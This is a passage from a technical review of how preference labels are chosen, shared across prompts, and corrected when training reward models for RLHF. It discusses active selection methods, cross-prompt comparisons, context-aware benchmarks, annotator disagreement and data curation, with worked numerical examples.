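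A further experiment used UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 prompts, with its original labels. Training on the tenth of prompts with the highest variance gave a length-corrected win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the full dataset. Guo and colleagues did not train on a random tenth for comparison, so this result does not show that choosing prompts by variance reduces the number of labels needed by 90%. A random tenth might have done nearly as well, since the model trained on the full dataset stopped improving after about two-thirds of its training. Ranking the prompts also requires a reward model already trained on other labels.

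Guo and colleagues describe the UltraFeedback labels as human, but GPT-4 produced them, as He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *AIR*. He and colleagues also reached the opposite conclusion about which prompts to choose. They collected answers to each prompt from five language models and had another model score them from 0 to 9. Training on prompts whose scores had a variance of at most 1.5 produced better models than training on higher-variance prompts, with gains of 3.7 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 4.6 on Arena-Hard.

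The two studies measure different things, so their results conflict less than they appear to. Answers to He and colleagues' low-variance prompts still differ, typically by more than a point between two answers at a variance of 1.5. A very high variance across different models may mean that one of them failed completely, and a model in training may learn little from avoiding such a failure. He and colleagues also got their best results from pairs with a moderate gap of two or three points. Neither study collected new labels from people, so it remains unclear how to choose prompts for human annotators.

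### Comparing answers to different prompts

An annotator could also compare answers to two different prompts, such as a tax question and a request for a poem, and decide which answer is better for its prompt. Sun and colleagues argue that such answers usually differ more in quality than two answers to the same prompt, which makes the labels more reliable.

They assume that an annotator picks the answer with the higher reward with probability σ(β · |difference in reward|). The number β measures the annotator's ability, and an annotator with β = 0 is guessing. In their example, the rewards of the answers follow a normal distribution. With β = 1, annotators label 67.5% of pairs correctly if the difference in reward has a variance of 1. This rises to 72.5% for a variance of 2, 77.8% for 4 and 84.3% for 10. (Sun and colleagues attach these percentages to the variance of a single answer's reward,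 but their formula gives them for the variance of the difference, which is twice as large.)

When two answers share a prompt, the variance comes only from differences between the answers. Comparing answers to different prompts adds the variance between prompts, since a model may answer tax questions better than it writes poems. If prompts contribute as much variance as answers, the total doubles. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of bell-shaped distributions including the normal, comparisons across prompts are on average at least as reliable as comparisons within a prompt.

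Labels that compare answers to different prompts partly measure which prompt is easier, but a developer usually has to choose between answers to one prompt. Suppose the tax answer is worse than the model's usual tax answers, and the poem is better than its usual poems. An annotator may still correctly prefer the tax answer if the model is much better at tax than at poetry. The table extends the normal example to show how often this matters. An answer counts as better for its prompt if it exceeds the average for its prompt by more than the other answer exceeds the average for its own.

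| Variance from answers | Variance from prompts | Label favours the higher reward | Label favours the answer that is better for its prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (same prompt) | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 72.5% | 65% |
| 1 | 3 | 77.8% | 62% |
| 1 | 9 | 84.3% | 59% |

As prompts differ more, the labels become more accurate overall but less informative about the choice that the developer has to make.

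A reward model can undo part of this damage because its input includes the prompt as well as the answer. It can learn that tax questions usually get better answers and attribute part of each result to the prompt, although some labels then go towards learning about prompts. Comparisons across prompts can also reveal preferences that same-prompt pairs hide. If the model always writes equally long answers to the same prompt, only a comparison across prompts can show whether people like brevity. But the developer has to assume that a difference in length means the same thing for both prompts.

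### What 40,000 simulated labels showed

Sun and colleagues tested the idea on two datasets of prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. Six language models wrote two answers to each training prompt, and an existing reward model served as the annotator, with β = 1. It compared the two answers to the same prompt in the ordinary condition and answers drawn at random from the whole dataset in the other. Each condition had 40,000 labels. They then trained reward models on the labels and used those models for best-of-N on new prompts.

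Cross-prompt labels led to better selected answers than same-prompt labels. Best-of-N chooses between answers to one prompt, so in this experiment the extra reliability of cross-prompt labels outweighed the information lost to differences between prompts. The experiment used the same number of each, so it does not show how many same-prompt labels would have given the same result.

A follow-up experiment by Sun and colleagues suggests that comparing across prompts helped because the paired answers differed more. They scored ten answers to each prompt. When they paired the two middle-ranked answers, labels on the same prompt often failed to produce a useful reward model, while labels across prompts did much better. When they paired the best answer with the worst, the advantage of comparing across prompts largely disappeared. Two answers drawn at random from the same prompt differed about as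 little as the two middle-ranked ones, which explains why random same-prompt pairs did poorly. A developer might therefore get much of the benefit by choosing more varied answers to the same prompt.

The simulated annotator also used the same β for comparisons within and across prompts, but people may find comparisons across prompts harder, because judging whether a tax answer is better than a poem is an unfamiliar task. When prompts and answers contribute equal variance, the gain in reliability disappears if β is 29% lower for comparisons across prompts. Sun and colleagues did not test this with human annotators.

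These labels also do not fit directly into DPO. The prompt-only term in its reward formula no longer cancels when the two answers belong to different prompts, and calculating it exactly would require summing over every answer the model could write. A separate reward model avoids this problem because it outputs the score itself.

### How uncertainty selects a question

A developer can use the labels collected so far to choose the next pair to label, instead of fixing all the pairs in advance. UserAlign does this among the answers to one prompt. The same idea works across many prompts when they share a reward model, because a label on one prompt can reduce uncertainty about another.

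Lin, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveDPO*, choose the prompt and the two answers together. They represent each pair by a vector z, which describes how small changes to the language model's weights would change the difference between the two answers' rewards. They add up the matrices zzᵀ for all the pairs chosen so far to get V, and then pick the pair with the largest value of

√(zᵀV⁻¹z).

Suppose that 99 of the pairs chosen so far differ only in length, by one unit, and one pair differs only in warmth, also by one unit. Another length pair would score 0.1 and another warmth pair would score 1, so the method would select the warmth pair to be labeled next.

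V depends on which pairs the developer has chosen, not on how people judged them. Lin and colleagues can therefore update it before any labels arrive, which keeps near-copies of a question out of the same batch. The rule also helps select the odd prompt that Das and colleagues constructed, which random selection almost always misses. After one label on any other prompt, the odd prompt has the highest score because no label so far concerns its second feature.

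Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that uncertainty alone is the wrong criterion if the goal is to rank every pair correctly. Suppose the estimated difference in reward is 2 for one pair, with a margin of error of 1.5, and 0.1 for another, with a margin of 0.5. The estimate for the first pair is less precise, but its order is already clear, because the difference is at least 0.5. The order of the second pair is still unknown. Their method therefore picks the pair with the largest value of

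margin of error − |estimated difference|,

which is −0.5 for the first pair and 0.4 for the second.

Zhao and Jun give an example in which this saves many labels. The answers in each of d pairs differ in a feature unique to that pair, so labels on one pair give no information about the others. The difference in reward is 1 for all but one pair, where it is ε. A method that always reduces the largest margin of error labels every pair almost equally often and needs on the order of d/ε² labels. Their method stops labeling the easy pairs early and needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

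The saving depends on requiring the better answer to be chosen in the last pair. Choosing the worse answer there lowers the reward by only 0.1, so a developer who accepts that shortfall need not label the pair. Without that pair, both methods need on the order of d labels.

Zhao and Jun also tested the method on human annotators' comparisons of chatbot replies. They kept the features of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, fixed and learned only the weights, choosing 50 pairs at a time. Averaged over 50 runs, their method predicted held-out preferences more accurately than random selection and four other selection rules, including the one Das and colleagues use. A rule that ignored the labels did well early and then stalled. Another, which always chose the pairs estimated to be closest to a tie, started slowly but eventually nearly matched Zhao and Jun's method.

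### A tenfold saving with 200,000 prompts

The largest reported saving in labels comes from Google DeepMind. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model on 200,000 different prompts, covering subjects such as writing, coding, mathematics and science, with at most one label per prompt. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback simulated the choices. The researchers then measured how often this reward model preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 1,000 prompts not used in training or tuning.

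The standard method, which the paper calls offline RLHF, collects all its labels on pairs of answers from the original model, then fits a reward model and trains the language model once. The paper's method works in batches of 64 prompts. It updates both the reward model and the language model after each batch, so the next labels are collected on answers from an improved model.

To choose a pair of answers for people to compare, the method generates 16 answers to the prompt, which form 120 pairs. The reward model has 100 small additional networks, each of which predicts how likely people are to prefer one answer to the other. If all of them predict 90% for a pair, a label probably adds little information. If half predict 20% and half predict 80%, a label helps to show which half is closer to the truth. The method selects the pair with the highest variance in these predictions.

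One of Asghari and colleagues' prompts asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The answers "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, formed the pair with the lowest variance. Variance was highest for "positive" and "Neutral.", where a choice shows which reading people consider right.

This method matched the win rate of offline RLHF with 200,000 labels while using fewer than 20,000. Asghari and colleagues measured this more than tenfold reduction directly, though with simulated choices. They cite two- to fivefold reductions in earlier work on active selection, which used a narrower range of prompts.

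Both methods in this comparison share labels across prompts, since each fits one reward model to all its labels. Each is tested on prompts with no labels, where a per-prompt method would have nothing to use. The factor of ten therefore measures the benefit of asking better questions and training the model as the labels arrive. It does not measure how many labels sharing saves.

The choice of questions explains only part of that factor. Asghari and colleagues' online method also did much better than offline RLHF when it used random pairs. They first had to prevent a collapse that earlier online methods suffered after some number of batches. Each update makes the language model more likely to produce an answer that the reward model favours and less likely to produce its rival. Adding a small positive number to both adjustments prevented the collapse. The researchers give a multiple only for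 the complete method, so the share due to choosing questions is unclear.

The method of Asghari and colleagues chooses which answers to compare but takes the prompts in a random order, and they leave choosing prompts to future work. Choosing both might save more labels, since some prompts have no informative pair among their 16 answers.

### The projected thousandfold saving

Asghari and colleagues also predict that their method with one million labels would match offline RLHF with one billion. This is an extrapolation. They fitted a curve of the form

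win rate = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

to the results of each method, where n is the number of labels and a and b are fitted numbers. The experiment had only 200,000 training prompts with one label each, so the prediction extends the offline curve to 5,000 times as many labels as anyone collected.

The prediction is very sensitive to b, which determines how fast a method improves. If two methods follow curves of this form, the saving grows in proportion to n raised to the power b₁/b₂ − 1, where b₁ belongs to the better method. For the saving to grow from about tenfold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at one million, b₁ has to be about 2.2 times b₂. If b₁ were only 1.5 times b₂, the saving at one million labels would be about 70-fold. The measured results support only the tenfold saving at 20,000 labels.

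### Uncertain pairs or clear differences

The most uncertain pair is not always the best one to label. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of choosing pairs for the UltraFeedback prompts. Thirty language models wrote the candidate answers, and a model judge supplied the labels. The researchers used each dataset to fine-tune a language model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows how much the scores rose above the starting model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The DPO column averages four benchmarks.

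| Pair chosen for each prompt | Gain after DPO | Reward model's gain on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain (InfoMax) | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Probably good against probably bad (DRTS) | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Large Qwen model against small one, no labels | 0.137 | 0.100 |

With DPO, choosing the most uncertain pair did worse than choosing at random. With reward models it did slightly better, but the difference was within the range the researchers attribute to chance.

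DRTS and DeltaUCB did much better by looking for pairs of answers with a large difference in quality. DRTS draws two reward functions at random from those that fit the labels so far, then compares the best answer under one with the worst answer under the other. DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one answer could plausibly beat the other by the most. With either method, 5,000 to 10,000 labels led to a better fine-tuned model than 60,000 labels on random pairs, at least a sixfold reduction. The reduction was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 chosen pairs, a third fewer, to match the full dataset without active selection.

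The last row makes the sixfold saving less impressive. Its pairs combine answers from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and one with 0.6 billion, and the larger model's answer is assumed to be better. These pairs used no preference labels, yet they gave the highest average after DPO, with most of the lead coming from AlpacaEval 2.0. On these benchmarks, then, much of what DPO learned was a general difference between strong and weak models, which requires little human judgement. The same pairs produced by far the worst reward model in the table, so they are a poor substitute for preference labels when the developer needs to rank many kinds of answers.

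The poor DPO result for uncertain pairs seems to conflict with Asghari and colleagues' success, but the two methods use labels differently. In DPO, the labelled pair is itself the example from which the language model learns, so comparing two similar answers teaches it little about what to write. Asghari and colleagues use labels to improve a reward model. That model then scores many further answers, including answers to prompts without new labels, and the language model learns mostly from the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The questions can therefore be uncertain while the training examples are clear. (The candidate answers also came from different sources, which may explain part of the difference.)

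A reward model can learn most from comparisons that fall between near-ties and obvious wins, as a calculation with one feature shows. Suppose the developer wants to know how much people value brevity, and can choose how much two answers differ in length. If u is the resulting difference in reward, the information that one label gives about the weight on brevity is proportional to u² · σ(u) · (1 − σ(u)). A larger difference in length makes the effect of brevity easier to see, but beyond some point nearly everyone chooses the same answer, so each label gives little information.

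The information is greatest at u = 2.4, where about 92% of people prefer the shorter answer. A label there gives about 11 times as much information as a label on a 60–40 pair, and about 9 times as much as one on a pair where 99.9% of people agree. If the difference in length is fixed instead, a near-tie is the most informative, because the logistic function is steepest there. Both rules require the developer to have a rough idea of people's preferences before asking, which is one reason to choose questions in stages as the labels arrive.

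## When does sharing across prompts mislead?

Each label changes a reward model's scores on other prompts as well as its own. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) shows that the size of this change depends on how similar the answers' internal representations are. Take a reward that is a weighted sum of fixed features. If the two answers in a labelled pair differ by z, one training step changes the reward difference at another prompt, where the answers differ by z′, by

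η · (1 − p) · (z · z′).

Here η is the step size and p is the probability that the model gave to the person's choice before the update. When z · z′ is positive, a label for the briefer answer at one prompt also raises the probability of the briefer answer at the other. This reduces the number of labels needed, but it pushes the model in the wrong direction at the second prompt if people want opposite things at the two prompts.

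### A style that suits most prompts

Suppose every prompt has a brief answer and a detailed one. At 80% of prompts, 90% of people prefer the brief answer, and at the other 20%, 90% prefer the detailed one. If brevity is the reward's only feature, the reward has to predict the same preference at every prompt. Brief answers win 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the labels, so the fitted reward difference approaches log(0.74/0.26), or 1.05 in favour of brevity.

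That reward picks the wrong answer for a fifth of prompts, and more labels make this outcome more certain. The chance that most labels favour detail is 11% with five random labels and almost zero with 100.

The developer needs a feature that combines the prompt with the answer, such as brevity multiplied by +1 at the first kind of prompt and by −1 at the second. A feature that describes only the prompt has the same value for both answers, so it cancels when they are compared. With the combined feature added, the answers differ by (1, 1) at the first kind of prompt and by (1, −1) at the second. The product of these differences, z · z′, is zero, so labels on one kind no longer affect the other. About 31 random labels are then enough, since they include the six or so minority labels needed to tell a 90–10 preference from a tie.

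A language model can compute such features from the text, but training may not lead it to use them. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that each pair of answers usually appears with only one prompt. A reward model can therefore reduce its loss by scoring the answers without using the prompt.

Length is a common shortcut for reward models. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* notes that people usually prefer more detailed answers, which are also longer. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tests reward models without such cues on 1,800 pairs of texts, in English and Chinese, that do not differ in length, grammatical errors or factual mistakes. Models that reach 95% on RewardBench's objective tasks scored 52.7% on these pairs, barely better than guessing. Some of the drop may be due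 to the subject, since literary taste is harder to predict than correctness.

### Separating the prompt's influence

Mao and colleagues split the reward difference between two answers into a part that depends on the prompt and a part that does not. If Δ(x) is the difference at prompt x, the prompt-free part is the number c for which

average of σ(Δ(x) − c) = 1/2,

taken over the prompts that could have produced those two answers. For example, if the difference is 3 at one prompt and 1 at another, equally likely prompt, then c = 2. The prompt-related parts are +1 and −1, so most of the preference has nothing to do with the prompt. If the differences were 2 and −2, c would be zero.

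When Mao and colleagues replaced the prompts in two training datasets with other prompts, the differences between the rewards that an existing eight-billion-parameter model gave to paired answers stayed centred on their original values. This is weak evidence that the rewards depend little on the prompt. If both answers are about tax and the new prompt is a request for a poem, neither answer fits, and the better tax answer may still be the better of the two.

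A new prompt can also lower both scores equally, which leaves their difference unchanged. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) compared reward models' average score for each prompt's answers with people's average rating. Across models, the correlation ranged from 0.40 to 0.58 with the real prompts, and from −0.03 to 0.15 when one fixed instruction replaced them all. Reward models therefore use the prompt to judge the general quality of its answers, although choosing between those answers depends only on the differences between their scores.

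A training experiment by Mao and colleagues gives more direct evidence of damage. For half of a preference dataset, they added a copy of each pair with the label reversed and an instruction in the prompt to give the longest or shortest possible answer, whichever made the originally rejected answer the right one. A small Llama model scored 52.0% on RewardBench after training on the original pairs alone, and 46.4% after training with the reversed copies. A model that took account of the instructions could have kept the original preferences.

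Their remedy is to train first on pairs with a small prompt-free difference and add the others later. This raised the score to 51.6%, almost undoing the damage. All three scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing, so they give little evidence of how large the effect would be in a useful model. In a more realistic test with 300,000 ordinary pairs and an eight-billion-parameter model, the same method raised accuracy from 72% to 82%. The method assumes that the two parts add up to the whole reward, which Mao and colleagues acknowledge may not suit every model.

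In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) add a direct measure of how well an answer fits its prompt. They train a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the answer alone, using four answers to each prompt so that differences in style tend to cancel. A large reconstruction error suggests the answer has strayed from the request.

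Including this error in reward-model training raised RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 86.8%. The decoder alone distinguished preferred from rejected answers no better than guessing, so it measures relevance rather than quality. Because a safe refusal can look off-topic, Lu and colleagues ignore the error when it counts too heavily against the preferred answer.

Penalizing a known shortcut can create another problem. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) subtracted a length penalty from the reward while training a small Llama model. Its answers became shorter, but they also expressed more confidence and were less accurate on open factual questions. Neither change occurred without the penalty. The researchers surveyed 30 published works on removing such biases and found none that reported enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed rather than replaced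 by another. They recommend measuring length, confidence and flattery in the answers a model gives after training, because scores on a fixed test set cannot show this replacement.

### Prompts that reverse the preference

A better test of whether a reward model uses the prompt keeps the two answers fixed and changes the context so that the other answer becomes better. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) introduced a dataset of such tests. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. An answer about vitamins and history is better for a nutrition class, and an answer about sales is better for a business competition. Every pair of answers in the dataset has two such contexts, so a model that ignores the context gets exactly half the choices right.

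When the prompt described the user's situation, an existing seven-billion-parameter reward model reached 74.9% accuracy. Training it on about 10,000 of these paired examples raised its accuracy to 96.2% on new prompts. On a separate dataset with a similar structure, accuracy rose from 67.9% to 78.7%, so the model had learned more than the format of the first dataset.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) extends the idea to four answers at a time. It starts with 3,371 prompts from existing test sets in chat, writing, reasoning and safety. For each prompt, language models wrote four answers that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Another model compared the four answers and wrote a new prompt for each, meant to make that answer the only suitable one. For example, a question about armed robbery became a request for a precise legal definition to match a terse,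 formal answer, and a request involving a workshop for teenagers to match a long, casual one.

Each new prompt also has two paraphrases. After filtering, the benchmark has 1,097 sets of four answers, with 12 prompts per set and 13,164 prompts in all. Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models. The first row of the table follows from the design because each answer is right for one prompt in four.

| | Pairs ranked correctly | Best of four chosen | Same ranking for all three phrasings |
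|---|---|---|---|
| Any reward that ignores the prompt | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3-8B) | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking four answers at once | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, scoring answers separately | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking four answers at once | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |

The best model at ranking pairs closes only two-fifths of the gap between the score of a model that ignores the prompt and a perfect score. The same model scores 93.7% on RewardBench, where one answer is usually better regardless of the prompt. Consistency alone is hard to interpret, because a reward that ignored the prompt would be perfectly consistent.

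Zhou and Li also compared a reward model with a DPO-trained model from the same family. The reward model ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly and the DPO model 55.4%. These figures may understate how well the models would serve real users, because language models wrote both the prompts and the answers, and some prompts may not single out one answer as clearly as intended.

Sometimes the prompt does not contain the context. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* bounds the error in a predicted reward difference by the error the model would make if given the true context plus the amount its prediction changes when it infers a different context. In the two-style example, a model could predict rewards correctly for each kind of prompt and still be off by 4.4 if it misclassified one kind as the other. A developer may then gain more by asking the user what the answer is for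 than by collecting another preference label.

### People who disagree

The 74% share for brevity could also arise if 80% of people preferred brief answers at every prompt, 20% preferred detailed ones, and everyone chose their preferred style 90% of the time. No feature of the prompt could then separate the two groups, so a single reward function would favor the wrong style for the minority at every prompt. Personal weights, like those in LoRe, can prevent this.

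Pooling can even favour the answer with the lower average reward, because a vote records which answer someone prefers but not by how much. Suppose 80% of people give a brief answer a reward 0.5 higher than a detailed one, while the other 20% give the detailed answer a reward 3 higher. The brief answer wins 62% of the first group's votes and 5% of the second's, or 50.7% overall. But if rewards are comparable between people, the detailed answer's average reward is 0.2 higher.

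Fitting a separate reward model to each group removes this bias, but a small group's model then has few labels to train on. In a test with film reviews, *SharedRep-RLHF* found that a minority had to supply about 20% of the data before separate models worked roughly as well for it as for the majority.

Another remedy is to describe the person in the reward model's input. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) finds that describing both a user's values and preferred style improves accuracy more than describing either alone, especially when the description includes which matters more. The input can also include examples of the person's past choices. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) infers a reward function from a few such examples and how long the person took to decide. It proves that response times make it possible to recover reward weights that choices alone leave undetermined.

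A model may still make little use of the examples. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) tests this by reversing the labels on some of a user's past choices so that the right answer to a new question also reverses. A model that relied on the labels would change its prediction. The paper instead proposes training the reward model on the user's labels at the time of use.

### Labels that add nothing

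Even millions of extra labels may not improve a reward model. While developing Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues took a model trained on a small checked dataset and added 12 million unchecked pairs from public sources. The resulting model was no better. When they curated the pairs first, performance rose steadily as they added data. In a later run, an eight-billion-parameter model needed to train on only about 290,000 pairs, 1.8% of an early 16-million-pair mixture, to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

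Random mistakes alone cannot easily explain why 12 million pairs added nothing. If a share e of labels is wrong at random, every preference shrinks toward a tie by a factor of 1 − 2e, and the number of labels needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)². With 20% wrong, that factor is 2.8, so 12 million labels would still be worth about 4.3 million correct ones. More likely, many pairs taught the model nothing new or shared systematic errors. Language models labelled much of the public data, and if they all favour long answers, collecting more of their labels reinforces that preference.

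Curation worked mainly because of human judgement. In the first round, the starting model averaged 71.0 points across benchmarks. Filtering the new pairs with language models added 0.1 points, while human filtering added 2.3. Showing the language models similar pairs that people had already labelled raised the gain from their filtering by 0.9 points.

The information available to annotators also made a large difference. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators had notes on the task and the qualities of a good answer, and 3.2 points when they had search engines, other tools and a full set of checking rules. Careful labels take longer, so the gain per hour of work is less clear.

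Liu and colleagues also focused the labelling on the reward model's weaknesses. For each human-labelled pair that the model got wrong, they retrieved eight similar pairs for language models to label. If the model gave the right choice a probability of 75%, they retrieved only two. Adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the final model's average from 85.8 to 88.6 points, since reversing a reliably wrong label corrects it.

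### When local labels should count for more

A developer can correct a shared reward model for a given prompt by collecting labels on that prompt. The shared model's estimate of the reward difference between two answers has a variance v, which shrinks as labels accumulate, and a bias b, which does not. The bias comes from missing features, pooling people with different tastes, or systematic errors in the labels. An estimate from m labels on that prompt alone has no such bias, provided the labels come from the people whose preferences matter, but its variance is about 4/m when the answers are close in quality.

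If the local estimate gets weight w and the shared one gets 1 − w, the expected squared error is

w² · 4/m + (1 − w)² · (b² + v).

This is smallest when

w = m / (m + m₀), where m₀ = 4 / (b² + v).

The shared estimate is therefore as accurate as an estimate from m₀ local labels, and the local estimate should get more weight than the shared one once m exceeds m₀. For a weighted sum of d features fitted to n labels, v averages about 4d/n, so m₀ is typically about 1/(b²/4 + d/n). The table uses d = 4,096.

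| Bias at this prompt, b | Worth of the shared estimate with 410,000 labels | With 41 million labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 local labels | 10,000 local labels |
| 0.2 | 50 | 99 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |

If the shared estimate is unbiased, collecting a hundred times as many shared labels makes it a hundred times as informative. But with a bias of 1, 41 million labels on other prompts are only as informative as four labels on the prompt itself.

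The formula is an approximation that breaks down when there are only a few local labels, since three votes out of three would imply an infinite reward difference. A safer method is to choose the difference D that minimizes

(logistic loss on the local labels) + (D − D_shared)² / (2(b² + v)).

Suppose the shared model favours brevity by 1.05, but four people at this prompt all choose the detailed answer. If the shared model's typical error is 1.5, the updated estimate favours detail by about 1.1. If its typical error is 0.2, the updated estimate still favours brevity by about 0.9, and the developer needs more labels for this prompt before changing the answer.

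The developer can estimate b² + v by collecting repeated labels on a random sample of prompts. With 20 labels on each of 100 prompts, the local estimates have a variance of about 0.2. If their mean squared difference from the shared estimates is 1.2, subtracting this variance leaves 1.0 for b² + v, and m₀ is 4. This test uses 2,000 labels and gives only an average over prompts. In the two-style example, the shared error is about 1.2 for the common kind of prompt and 3.2 for the rare kind, so the developer should estimate it separately for each kind.

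A developer who requests local labels only when the reward model is uncertain will miss some of the worst errors. Disagreement among networks, which Asghari and colleagues' method uses, can reveal a large variance, but it can't reveal a bias that the networks share because they all lack the same feature. In the two-style example, after 10,000 labels, networks that use only brevity would all rank the wrong answer higher on the minority prompts, with high confidence. To find such errors, the developer also has to label some prompts on which the networks agree.

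A correction also has to change the score differences between a prompt's answers, not just shift all the scores equally. An equal shift matters when a developer selects training data from many prompts at once, but Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found no easy improvement there either. Subtracting each prompt's average score lowered the rated helpfulness of the selected answers for all six main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 on a 0-to-4 scale. Several learned adjustments, including a separate correction based on the prompt, gave no clear benefit.

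Labelling every prompt several times would give up most of the saving from sharing, so a developer can apply one correction to a whole group of prompts. For instance, the shared model might add an extra weight on detail for medical questions. One label on each of 50 medical questions then helps to estimate that weight, which also applies to medical questions that nobody has labelled. The correction will still be wrong for a medical question that needs a one-line answer, such as which number to call in an emergency.
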